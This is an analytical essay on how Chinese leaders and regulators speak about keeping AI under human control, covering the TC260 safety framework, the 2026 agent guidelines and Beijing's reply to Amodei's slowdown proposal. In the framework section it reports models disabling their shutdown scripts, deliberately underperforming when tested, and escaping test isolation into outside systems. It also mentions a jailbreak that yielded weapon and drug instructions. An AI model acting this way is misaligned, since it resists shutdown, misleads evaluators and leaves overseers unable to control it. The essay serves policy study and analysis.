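Ding spoke about AI again on 3 September 2026 at the Eastern Economic Forum, a Russian event, where he made four points. According to Sputnik's *丁薛祥：確保人工智能始終能夠處於人類的掌控之中至關重要* (2026), the first was development and the second was safety. On safety, he called it crucial (至關重要) that AI always remain under human control. He stated this idea of human control over the machine more plainly than he had at Davos, but only as a goal alongside development.

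### Control for humanity

China's UN ambassador described control more concretely to the Security Council in July 2023, eighteen months before Ding went to Davos. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang Jun (2023) compared AI that escapes regulation to a "runaway wild horse" and made "safety and controllability" the second of five principles. Under that heading he asked for testing over a system's whole life cycle, so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He also wanted to rule out "autonomous machine killing" and told leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

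That last demand is a condition on the use of AI and even on its development, though Zhang Jun did not say who would decide which technologies are too risky. Mankind is the intended beneficiary, but in practice governments and companies would control the button, because mankind as a whole cannot press it and he also wanted each country to govern AI according to its own "national conditions".

Zhang Jun raised the subject of national advantage in the speech by accusing "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing the development of others. He also opposed using AI to gain military hegemony. He cited the 2017 plan as evidence of China's responsible conduct and named some of its principles, including "technology leadership" and open source, but did not mention its aim of a first-mover advantage.

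Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative three months later, on 18 October 2023, at a forum for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Within a week, Zhang Jun had asked the UN to circulate the text to the General Assembly. His letter precedes the text in *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Zhang, 2023).

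China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) states as goals that AI should be "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable" and that developers should ensure it "always remains under human control". It also makes a safe society a precondition for AI development, which is to proceed "on the premise of ensuring social security" and respecting humanity's rights and interests. That sentence does not address how fast AI develops or who leads.

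This text again presents control of AI as a benefit to humanity and access to it as a benefit to individual countries. The ministry says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength, and opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", presumably a reference to American limits on chip sales. The text also supports political control, saying that AI suppliers must obey the laws of the countries they sell to and that nobody may use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order".

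The initiative calls for AI technologies to be available to the public on open-source terms and, in the next paragraph, for AI to stay under human control. These requests are hard to reconcile because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough hardware can run a copy that the developer cannot stop.

Premier Li Qiang was blunter at Davos on 16 January 2024, saying that human beings must control the machines instead of having the machines control them, according to Caixin's *China Premier Says Humans Must Control Machines in AI Development* (2024). He added that there should be "a red line that must not be crossed" and that AI should benefit "the overwhelming majority of mankind", according to an AFP report carried by Business Recorder. A red line implies that some AI is off limits, which is close to a condition of use, but neither report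 specifies where Li would draw it.

Li's remark, like Ding's a year later, was not part of his prepared speech. *From Sam Altman to António Guterres* (Whiting, 2024), an article on the forum's website, places Li's comments on AI in his special address. But the published text of the address, *Davos 2024* (Li, 2024), does not mention controlling machines. It mentions AI once, in a list of technologies that Chinese businesses are applying "at a faster pace". The AI remarks seem to come from the conversation with Schwab that followed, which Trivium China's *LQ on AI at WEF* (2024) singled out. Such answers carry less authority than a drafted speech. Ding's carries more weight than Li's because Chinese diplomats later published a summary of it.

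### The objection that these lines are for foreigners

Alex Colville, writing for China Media Project in late 2025, argues that foreign scientists are too easily impressed by this kind of language. He says Chinese leaders have stated "only too clearly" at home that AI is first of all a means of raising China's global standing. As evidence, he cites Xi's 2018 remarks to the Politburo and the 2017 plan, which he reads as putting international status ahead of security and economic growth. Appearing concerned about safety may then serve the government's wider aims, including selling Chinese AI abroad.

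Li's actions at home give the argument some support. Two months after telling an audience at Davos that humans must control machines, he toured a driverless-car zone, the technology company Baidu, a chip equipment maker and an AI research institute in Beijing. Mo (2024), in *Premier calls for promotion of AI*, reports that Li urged wider use of AI to speed up "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth driven by advanced technology.

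Colville also points to the companies' conduct. He and his colleagues used a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier to get DeepSeek's R1 and an Alibaba model to give accurate instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and napalm. This took about five minutes, while British government testers reported that some models took up to seven hours to break. Seven hours is the top of the British range, so the comparison is a little unfair, but five minutes is still poor braking. The test was about misuse by a customer, so it doesn't show whether the companies could stop a model that acted against their wishes.

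The content of Chinese safety rules is stronger evidence. China Media Project describes standards the CAC released in March 2025, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The standards list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. If these are the brakes Ding had in mind, they mostly stop models from making politically unacceptable statements about subjects such as Taiwan.

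### What home audiences hear

Talk of controlling AI also appears in texts for Chinese readers, so it isn't meant only for foreign audiences. The State Council and the Politburo were using "controllable" before any of these speeches. Zhang Jun's request for risk warning and response mechanisms has a close counterpart in the Politburo readout of April 2025.

Chinese media have also raised the question of human control over AI with ordinary readers at home since at least the summer of 2026. In August the broadcaster 第一财经 asked in *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026) (roughly, "AI is racing ahead: how do we hit the brakes?") whether people could still stop an AI that had begun to improve itself. The same month the party journal Qunzhong printed *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, an essay in which Tang Shiqi (2026), a Peking University dean, asks how people can stay in charge of something more intelligent than they are. Tang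 writes about humankind throughout and does not suggest that solving the problem would give China an advantage over anyone.

Others have preserved Ding's "only if" less well. In September 2026, the party secretary of Guangxi, a region bordering Vietnam, used Ding's image at a meeting with Southeast Asian ministers. He said that people must learn to use both the accelerator and the brakes, and must not give up developing AI because it is risky, according to *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (Meng, 2026), which retold the remarks for Chinese readers. In his version, the driver needs both pedals, but the brakes are no longer what makes speed possible.

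A commentary on the state broadcaster's website, 央视网's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), does contain a full conditional. It explains Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, where speed stands for development and steadiness for safety. It concludes that only (唯有) a horse that does both can keep galloping in a direction that benefits humanity, which makes development as well as safety a condition for that outcome.

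Chinese leaders' messages to foreign and domestic audiences differ most on competition. Ding told the Davos audience that China would not compete excessively, a statement that Xinhua's English report left out. Three months later, Xi told the Politburo how to "gain an advantage" in AI. Colville is right on this point, and his reading is compatible with real concern about safety. Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that such concern had become a higher priority for Beijing while remaining tied to geopolitical competition.

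The nearest thing to a link between safety and advantage is in Colville's own evidence, in an expert commentary published with a CAC safety framework. According to the commentary, the framework will help "gain international trust in safety and compliance", and so lay the foundation for Chinese AI "to expand globally". On that argument, safe AI, or at least a reputation for it, would be a condition of commercial advantage, because China needs it to win foreign customers. Convincing documents might satisfy that condition without anyone having to stop an AI system.

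## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its loss-of-control scenarios

The AI Safety Governance Framework, which one commentary recommended as a way for Chinese AI to win trust abroad, contains an unusually detailed official account of how people might lose control of AI. Its drafters have revised it twice since 2024, each time treating the danger as nearer. They want AI to stay under human control to protect public safety and human survival, and they do not connect that control with a lead over other countries. The checks that Chinese law requires before a model's release mostly concern what the model says rather than loss of control.

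### Authorship and legal force

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body under the CAC, publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. The first version came out on 9 September 2024, the second on 15 September 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. The official announcement of the third version, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre among the drafters. Companies also take part, and *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0.

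The framework is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. In the Chinese text of the interview, in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares version 3.0 to a ruler (尺子).

TC260 also turns the framework into technical standards. Four months after version 1.0, it circulated a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework, and ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework with the US standards agency's voluntary AI guidance, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle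 Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI policy.

Sheehan and Singer judge that the framework's main audience is domestic, though it could also be diplomacy. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) states that its purpose is to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, and the committee supplied its own English translation. But the CAC launched version 2.0 at a Chinese event when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards.

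### How the scenario changed

According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 could not rule out in 2024 that AI would one day obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, develop self-awareness and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The early steps would make the later ones easier. A system with its own computing power can run copies of itself, which keep running if an operator switches one off.

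The 2025 version added a sudden gain in intelligence to the start of this scenario. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the warning that AI may undergo "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" before it acquires resources and copies itself. A leap would make the warning system that Xi had asked for in April 2025 less reliable. Testers can see a model approaching a dangerous threshold if its abilities grow gradually, but a model that leaps may pass the threshold between two tests, so some means of control would have to be in place before any warning arrived.

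TC260 proposed such means in the same version. In a new addendum on trustworthy AI, it put human control first and asked developers to build it in at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control". It also added a governing principle, 可信应用、防范失控, which it translates as "ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". The addition came ten months before Xi's first known use of 失控 about AI.

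TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats part of the danger as already present. Its preface states that AI has already (已) shown a "self-accelerating trend", as Thorbecke (2026) translates it in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, meaning that models learn and optimise by themselves and recursively improve themselves. The preface draws a mild conclusion from this, which is that "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) are needed over whether the technology will develop faster than people can foresee, or in a direction they cannot control.

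The drafters are more concrete in a boxed passage on "unexpected autonomous behaviour", which draws on reports from the industry:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue a task.
- Some noticed that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a better verdict.
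- Some exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real outside systems.

TC260 names no models, but the last item resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, similarly got around the restrictions of a British government test in August.

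According to the passage, such behaviour challenges the "operational controllability" (操作可控性) and "interruptibility" (可中断性) of AI. Here "controllable" clearly refers to human control of the machine, whereas Chinese leaders' speeches are rarely this precise about the term.

Version 3.0 also gives AI agents and robots their own risk categories, and an appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up about nine of the Chinese text's 48 pages. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, for example by running programs or operating other software. TC260 warns that an agent given a legitimate task may decide to attack a computer system, and then do so, without any person intending it.

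The principle of preventing loss of control now lists agents as a prominent risk. Its proposed measures are laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, almost exactly the list in the Politburo readout of April 2025. TC260 has therefore copied the leadership's measures but described the danger in much more detail. The warning about self-improvement later appeared in a more authoritative publication, the party's theory journal *Qiushi*. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down.

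### Interpretations of the new principle

Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote one of the expert commentaries on version 2.0. According to Jiang, Hong describes the new principle as a guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development, and as a commitment to keep AI firmly under human control. Sheehan and Singer translate another passage, in which Hong calls the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes. Hong's two examples are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving behaviour that nobody can control, though only the second is loss of control in the narrow sense.

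Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory went further in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang lists national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity as the things to be protected. Of these, only national security involves other countries, and Wang treats it as a bottom line, something China must avoid losing.

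Hong does mention global competition, but argues that the framework supports the healthy development of China's AI sector and shows other countries that China is willing to cooperate on rules. This is closer to an argument about reputation than to one about keeping control of powerful AI.

Sheehan and Singer are more cautious than either commentator. They count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and ask which ones the party cares about most. Concern about political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they do not expect that to change. But they also say the party fears that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". A ruling party that wants to direct everything important in the country has reason to worry about a system that nobody can direct. If so, Beijing could want human control of AI for largely political reasons, and the usual contrast between human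 control and party control would matter less for predicting what it does.

Overall, they judge that Beijing gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", though the technical detail may be a sign that its talk of safety is becoming more than symbolic. This fits the wording of version 3.0, where one sentence in the chapter on principles calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and then calls the prevention of risks the starting point and the ultimate aim (出发点和落脚点). According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who believe that can warn about human survival and still put innovation first, because they don't expect to have to choose between innovation and safety.

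Of the three grades, the principle of preventing loss of control fits that of a stated goal, because TC260 introduces human control with 确保 ("ensure") but makes nothing depend on it. Another principle, that timely prevention of risks will "better" protect and support innovation (更好保障支持创新发展), comes slightly closer to a condition of speed. Under this principle, control helps innovation but is not required for it.

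In the passages on regulatory sandboxes, "controllable" even works as a permission. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a new product under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. TC260 wants officials to use sandboxes and similar mechanisms in which the risk is controllable (风险可控), so that new technology has room to fail and improve. A trial can go ahead only if its risk is containable, but this condition of use is meant to let more products be tried.

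### The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

The CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip, and the agent starts moving money between the user's bank accounts. The developer first has to discover this, which requires some record of what the agent does. The developer could then intervene by correcting the agent's plan, or block the agent by cutting off its access to the bank. To recover, someone has to reverse the transfers. Recovery is harder if an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, because blocking the agent afterwards does not bring the file back.

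These duties match the oversight and intervention part of the Tsinghua glossary's definition. They address wrong objectives only after an agent has started to misbehave. They also call for improving an ability, which is a weaker requirement than having it.

The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The other three are familiar cybersecurity problems in which an attacker corrupts a system or finds a way in. An agent can get out of control without an attacker, so the CAC has extended a list of security threats to include the product itself.

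The guidelines also say that users should keep the final decision over whatever an agent decides autonomously, which gives authority to the customer rather than the developer or the state. This will be difficult in practice because people use agents to avoid making every small decision. Users who have to approve each step might as well do the task themselves, but approving everything without looking would leave them without real control. Much will depend on which decisions an agent has to bring back to its user.

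In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment describes a wider shift in Beijing's attention this year, from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Wang doubts that either the Chinese or the American government is prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

### What developers must show before release

If human control were a condition of use, a developer would have to show before release that people can direct and stop the model, and a regulator could refuse a model that failed. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Chinese rules and found that they mainly target harmful content and security problems. The table compares their findings with the agent guidelines and the newest version of the framework.

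| Document | Force | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Register the model and pass a security assessment before public release |
| Basic security requirements for generative AI, 2025 | Recommended standard | Test for 31 categories of risk |
| Emergency response guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | Monitor the service, grade incidents by severity, respond and recover |
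| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Guidance | Keep AI under human control and match safeguards to the level of risk |
| Agent guidelines, 2026 | Joint guidelines | Discover, block and recover from improper behaviour; leave final decisions to users |
| Industry safety commitments, 2024 and 2025 | Voluntary | Assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards |

The first document, the Interim Measures, is the enforceable one. Article 17 requires a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise society to register its model and pass the assessment. The criteria in Article 4 require the model to uphold core socialist values and avoid discrimination, and the provider to compete fairly, respect people's rights and make the service adequately transparent and reliable.

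A model could probably meet all of these criteria and still disable its own shutdown script. The word "reliable" might be read to rule this out, but the standard that implements the criteria refers only to the reliability of the service. China therefore makes control over what a model writes a condition of use, but at most implies that people must be able to stop the model.

Another limit of the assessment is that it comes at the end of development, because it applies to services for the public. The self-improvement that version 3.0 warns about would happen earlier, inside a company, where a model could help build its successor long before anyone registered either model.

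Later legal texts have not closed this gap. The Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI in October 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that the clause created no new legal requirements. It also reports that the emergency response guidelines refer only briefly to the risks of the most advanced models. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarises news reports from November, describes plans for safety standards that would cover AI from development onwards, but gives no date for them.

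Zhang and colleagues want regulators to demand evaluations of catastrophic risk and to require leading developers to maintain "frontier safety policies". In such a policy, a company commits in advance to specific precautions if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous ability. China already has a template in the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", at which a developer adds safeguards, and "red lines", at which it may have to restrict a model's development or release. Loss of control is one of the risks covered, so the framework makes control a condition for using a model, and even for developing it, but no company has to adopt the framework.

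Companies have promised some of this voluntarily. Seventeen signed the safety commitments of December 2024, which include alignment checks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Another five joined when the industry updated the text in July 2025. Outsiders have little way of checking whether the companies keep these promises. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities, but it did not publish the results. A Concordia AI survey of thirteen Chinese developers found that only three had published risk evaluation results.

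Newer figures from Concordia AI measure how models behave instead of how open companies are. According to headlines in its *AI Safety in China*, monitoring for the first quarter of 2026 found better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. In August its risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026. A benchmark can identify dangerous models, but it doesn't keep them off the market. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's support centre says that China urgently needs regular professional testing of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun, of the academy that helped draft version 3.0, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third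 parties verify the results and regulators do spot checks.

Open-weight models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers, make control after release even harder. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users may remove or weaken such a model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy. The agent guidelines' duty to block bad behaviour has little effect once the agent runs on someone else's computer. According to the interview with Wen, version 3.0 names prohibited ways of downloading and using open models, but this makes users responsible, and the document does not bind them.

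### Rivalry in the framework

The preface and principles of version 3.0 contain nothing about China leading in AI. Other countries appear there as partners in making rules. Wen argues that companies that follow the framework will win users' trust, but this would help a company against its domestic competitors as much as it would help China against other countries.

The catalogue of risks does mention rivalry. TC260 accuses "certain countries" (个别国家) of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the supply of chips, software and services. It lists this under supply-chain security, alongside faulty components, so the concern here is China's lack of control over its suppliers.

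The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closer to the question of national power in a sentence on cyber defence, which says that uneven AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. The day before version 3.0 came out, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. In both cases, the stronger side's advantage comes from having more capable models. Neither TC260 nor Chen suggests that the stronger side would lose that advantage if it could not control its models.

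## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech and Beijing's reply to calls to slow down

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that AI should always be under human control, and that measures against loss of control (失控) must keep improving. He did not present either as a condition for speed or national advantage. He said that going faster makes control more urgent, whereas Ding Xuexiang had said that good brakes let a driver go faster. Two months later Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the most advanced AI worldwide, and Beijing rejected the idea. The rejection is weak evidence of how much speed Beijing would give up for control, because Amodei also wanted Washington to keep China behind.

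### The speech in Chinese and English

Four sentences in the bilingual text of the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), bear on control.

| Subject | Official English | Chinese connective | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | 确保 (ensure) | Stated goal |
| Other countries | oppose "placing one country's security over that of others" | 同时 (at the same time) | No condition |
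| The steed | "gallops with both speed and stability" | 让 (let, so that) | Stated goal, perhaps with a hint that control helps speed |
| Loss of control | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | 越是……越要 (the more … the more must) | Stated goal that grows more urgent as AI speeds up |

The sentence on human control comes in the second of Xi's four points. He asks countries to take "inherent and secondary risks" seriously and to set up the same monitoring and response measures he described to the Politburo in April 2025. The phrase about human control goes back to the initiative he announced in 2023, and he does not make anything in the sentence conditional on that control.

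In the next sentence Xi opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, write that China had raised this objection before. Xi names no country, but he is fairly clearly referring to the United States, which justifies its limits on chip sales on national security grounds. He discusses rivalry and human control in the same paragraph but links them only with "at the same time". He does not say that control helps a country win the AI race, but this is weak evidence that he doesn't believe it, because he would hardly have said so to an audience of foreign leaders.

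The steed is a 千里马, a horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. In the official English translation, Xi wants to ensure both that AI is safe and that the horse runs fast and steadily. In Chinese, the clause about the horse follows the one about safe, reliable and controllable AI, and 让 ("let" or "make") can introduce a result. On that reading, control helps the horse run fast, though Xi doesn't say that it would be slow without control. The translation also changes the start of the sentence, making Xi sound more cautious. In Chinese, he says that China gives development and security equal weight (并重), while in English he says that it lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

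The translators lost more in the closing passage. In the Chinese, the faster AI develops, the more accurately people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how much to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The English mentions AI's "staggering speed" only as background to a list of duties, without saying that faster development makes those duties more demanding.

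Xi's sentence describes AI development as already accelerating, which Ding's car comparison does not. Xi asks for faster work on controls so that they keep up, but he does not ask for development to slow down. His call for precise regulation is probably a warning against too much regulation as well as too little.

### Warnings missing from the summaries

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's forum on the conference that Xi had already sounded the alarm in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. In the readout of that session, which CSIS presents bilingually as *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi tells officials only to "guard against related risks", and the term 失控 does not appear.

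*Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026) notes that the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published the full speech on 1 June. In the Chinese text, Xi asks officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, and his first example is technology going out of control (技术失控). Arcesati is right about the speech, though the public had to wait four months to read the warning.

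That warning, which comes in the last of Xi's five points, covers much more than AI. His list of future industries includes quantum technology, biomanufacturing, fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, meaning AI that runs a robot or another physical machine.

In January, Xi is more definite about what speed depends on. He says that scientific breakthroughs largely determine how fast, how widely and how deeply future industries develop (*Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, a translation of most of the speech; Xi, 2026). He values these industries partly because they help China seize the "commanding heights" of science and technology. He also tells officials to choose the right pace, but his reasons are national needs, technical maturity and available resources. His concern there is that local governments will follow fashions and waste money.

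Xi spoke about AI again on 8 July, at a joint meeting for the national science awards and the assemblies of China's two academies (Xinhua, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation*, 2026). In the full text, printed in Hubei Daily (2026), he says that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies is increasingly apparent. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a change of tone, from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong". One sentence is weak evidence for such a change, and the speech does not contain the term 失控 ("loss of control").

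Near the start of the speech, Xi calls scientific strength and the ability to innovate a country's core competitiveness (核心竞争力), and concludes that China must speed up its drive for self-reliance. His call for "safe and controllable" science comes much later, in the last of six points. He mentions China's position in the world there too, because he wants China to have more influence over international rules. But that influence would come from taking part in rule-making, and China could gain it without getting better at controlling AI.

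The news summary in the same issue of Hubei Daily leaves out the double-edged sword. Nine days later, the Foreign Ministry's English account of the Shanghai speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), made a similar cut. It kept "always under human control" but omitted the reference to loss of control and the image of the steed.

All three summaries omit the most specific warning, though editors may have cut it for length. The April 2025 readout may also omit a specific warning, which slightly weakens any argument from its exact wording. It is less likely to omit a whole argument that China needs control to win, since the full texts from January and July 2026 contain no such argument.

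### Human control and human judgment

Arcesati writes that the party sees human control as a precondition for the future Xi wants, in which people work alongside intelligent machines and robots make the economy grow. That would make control a condition for using AI. Xi did not use the word "precondition" in July, so this is an inference from a decade of Chinese policy.

Arcesati also doubts that Chinese leaders are worried about alignment, meaning whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. The best sign that they might be is the distinction between inherent (内生) and secondary (衍生) risks. An inherent risk comes from how people designed or trained the system, and a secondary risk comes from the effects of using it. Inherent risks would include a model that works against its developers, but also one that invents facts or that a hacker can easily fool, so the distinction is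 weak evidence of concern about alignment.

Arcesati points to an essay that *Qiushi* published just before the speech for a wider meaning of human control. This is probably *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans"), dated 15 July, by Wen Ping (2026), a pen name for commentaries. Wen worries that people will stop judging for themselves and submit to whatever an algorithm puts out, and that their work will shrink to labelling data. Wen sees a deeper danger in AI that decides who gets information, resources and opportunities while ordinary people can neither understand nor question it. The essay does not describe machines disobeying people. Wen cites Marx on machines as extensions of human powers and blames "Western instrumental rationalism" for the belief that efficiency is the measure of everything.

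Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat first. The system follows its instructions exactly, and the staff can switch it off at any time, but after two years nobody there remembers how to decide without it. Wen would say that people had lost control, even though an engineer would call the system controllable.

Using the construction 才能 ("only then can"), Wen writes that only an ever tighter web of people-centred institutions can ensure that AI benefits humanity. This condition doesn't involve speed or other countries. Wen also writes that the more powerful the technology, the more promptly rules must follow, which is almost what Xi said in Shanghai two days later. Xi also called AI a "trusted tool for humanity". Either the two texts came from the same drafting process or their writers used the same stock phrases.

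Xi's idea of losing control may therefore include Wen's. The measures Xi asked for suggest that he was also thinking of something more sudden, since an emergency response team can disconnect a runaway agent but can't restore people's habit of thinking for themselves.

### Chinese models near the frontier

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributes the new tone to the progress of Chinese AI. While Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and relied on detailed rules for applications. Lu argues in DigiChina's forum that now that the models are approaching the frontier, China must engage with other countries' safety concerns to be a credible global leader. In 2025 more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state asked the UN for binding red lines on AI. Chinese leaders have a reason to show such people that they take these concerns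 seriously and share them, especially in markets where China hopes to sell its AI.

This is close to a condition of advantage, though Lu states it rather than Xi. To meet it, China would mainly have to show that it takes safety seriously. Lu leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic and whether actions will follow. The placement of safety in Xi's speeches fits the idea that foreign audiences matter. It was the second of four points in Shanghai, but part of the last point in his January and 8 July speeches, both to Chinese audiences. Those two speeches were about science and industry in general, so the comparison is rough.

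Lu's account agrees with the Carnegie Endowment's, in which Beijing tightens control when it feels strong. Thorbecke reports a less flattering view of Chinese AI from Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to encounter the risks that Americans were debating. He said developers "may need to speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks". Xu acknowledged the need for balance, but in his account developers speed up first, and concern about control follows from that.

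Chinese developers may already be closer to those risks than Xu thinks. Thorbecke cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate how far Chinese work on self-improving AI has advanced, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

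### Tighter rules and open models

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to lead to tighter regulation, probably with more capability testing before models are released and stricter limits on what companies may release. That would move China towards making human control a condition of use. The Straits Times reports that in August Sun Xiaobo, a Foreign Ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. This fits Schaefer's forecast, though such research can go on for years without producing a law.

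People at the conference discussed more specific controls. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, reports in DigiChina's forum that one question was whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from manufacture to retirement to allow real-time safety monitoring. An identity number would let the authorities trace a robot to its owner, but they would need some other means of stopping it.

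How Beijing handles open models will show how serious it is about such limits. Xi called for both open source and human control, as he had in his 2023 initiative. Schaefer sees a commercial and political reason to give up control over released models, since cheap open models could make much of the world dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few alternatives. If Beijing restricted them, it would sacrifice some of that advantage to keep control.

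Even then, Beijing's motive might be unclear. Arcesati mentions media reports of possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese open models. Officials might want these because they fear what the models could do or because they don't want Chinese know-how to leak abroad, and foreign users would see the same restrictions either way.

### Amodei's proposal and the Chinese replies

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026. He wrote that the leading AI companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" to gain time to manage the risks. He proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

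The same essay contained a plan for staying ahead of China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. According to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), he warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

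The first Chinese replies came within two days. The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Its editorial writers also used the vocabulary of AI safety, arguing that excluding China from global AI innovation would increase the "risks of loss of control". They may have meant that countries working apart repeat each other's mistakes and have nobody to warn them. By that reasoning, control depends on cooperation, and American chip policy is a safety problem.

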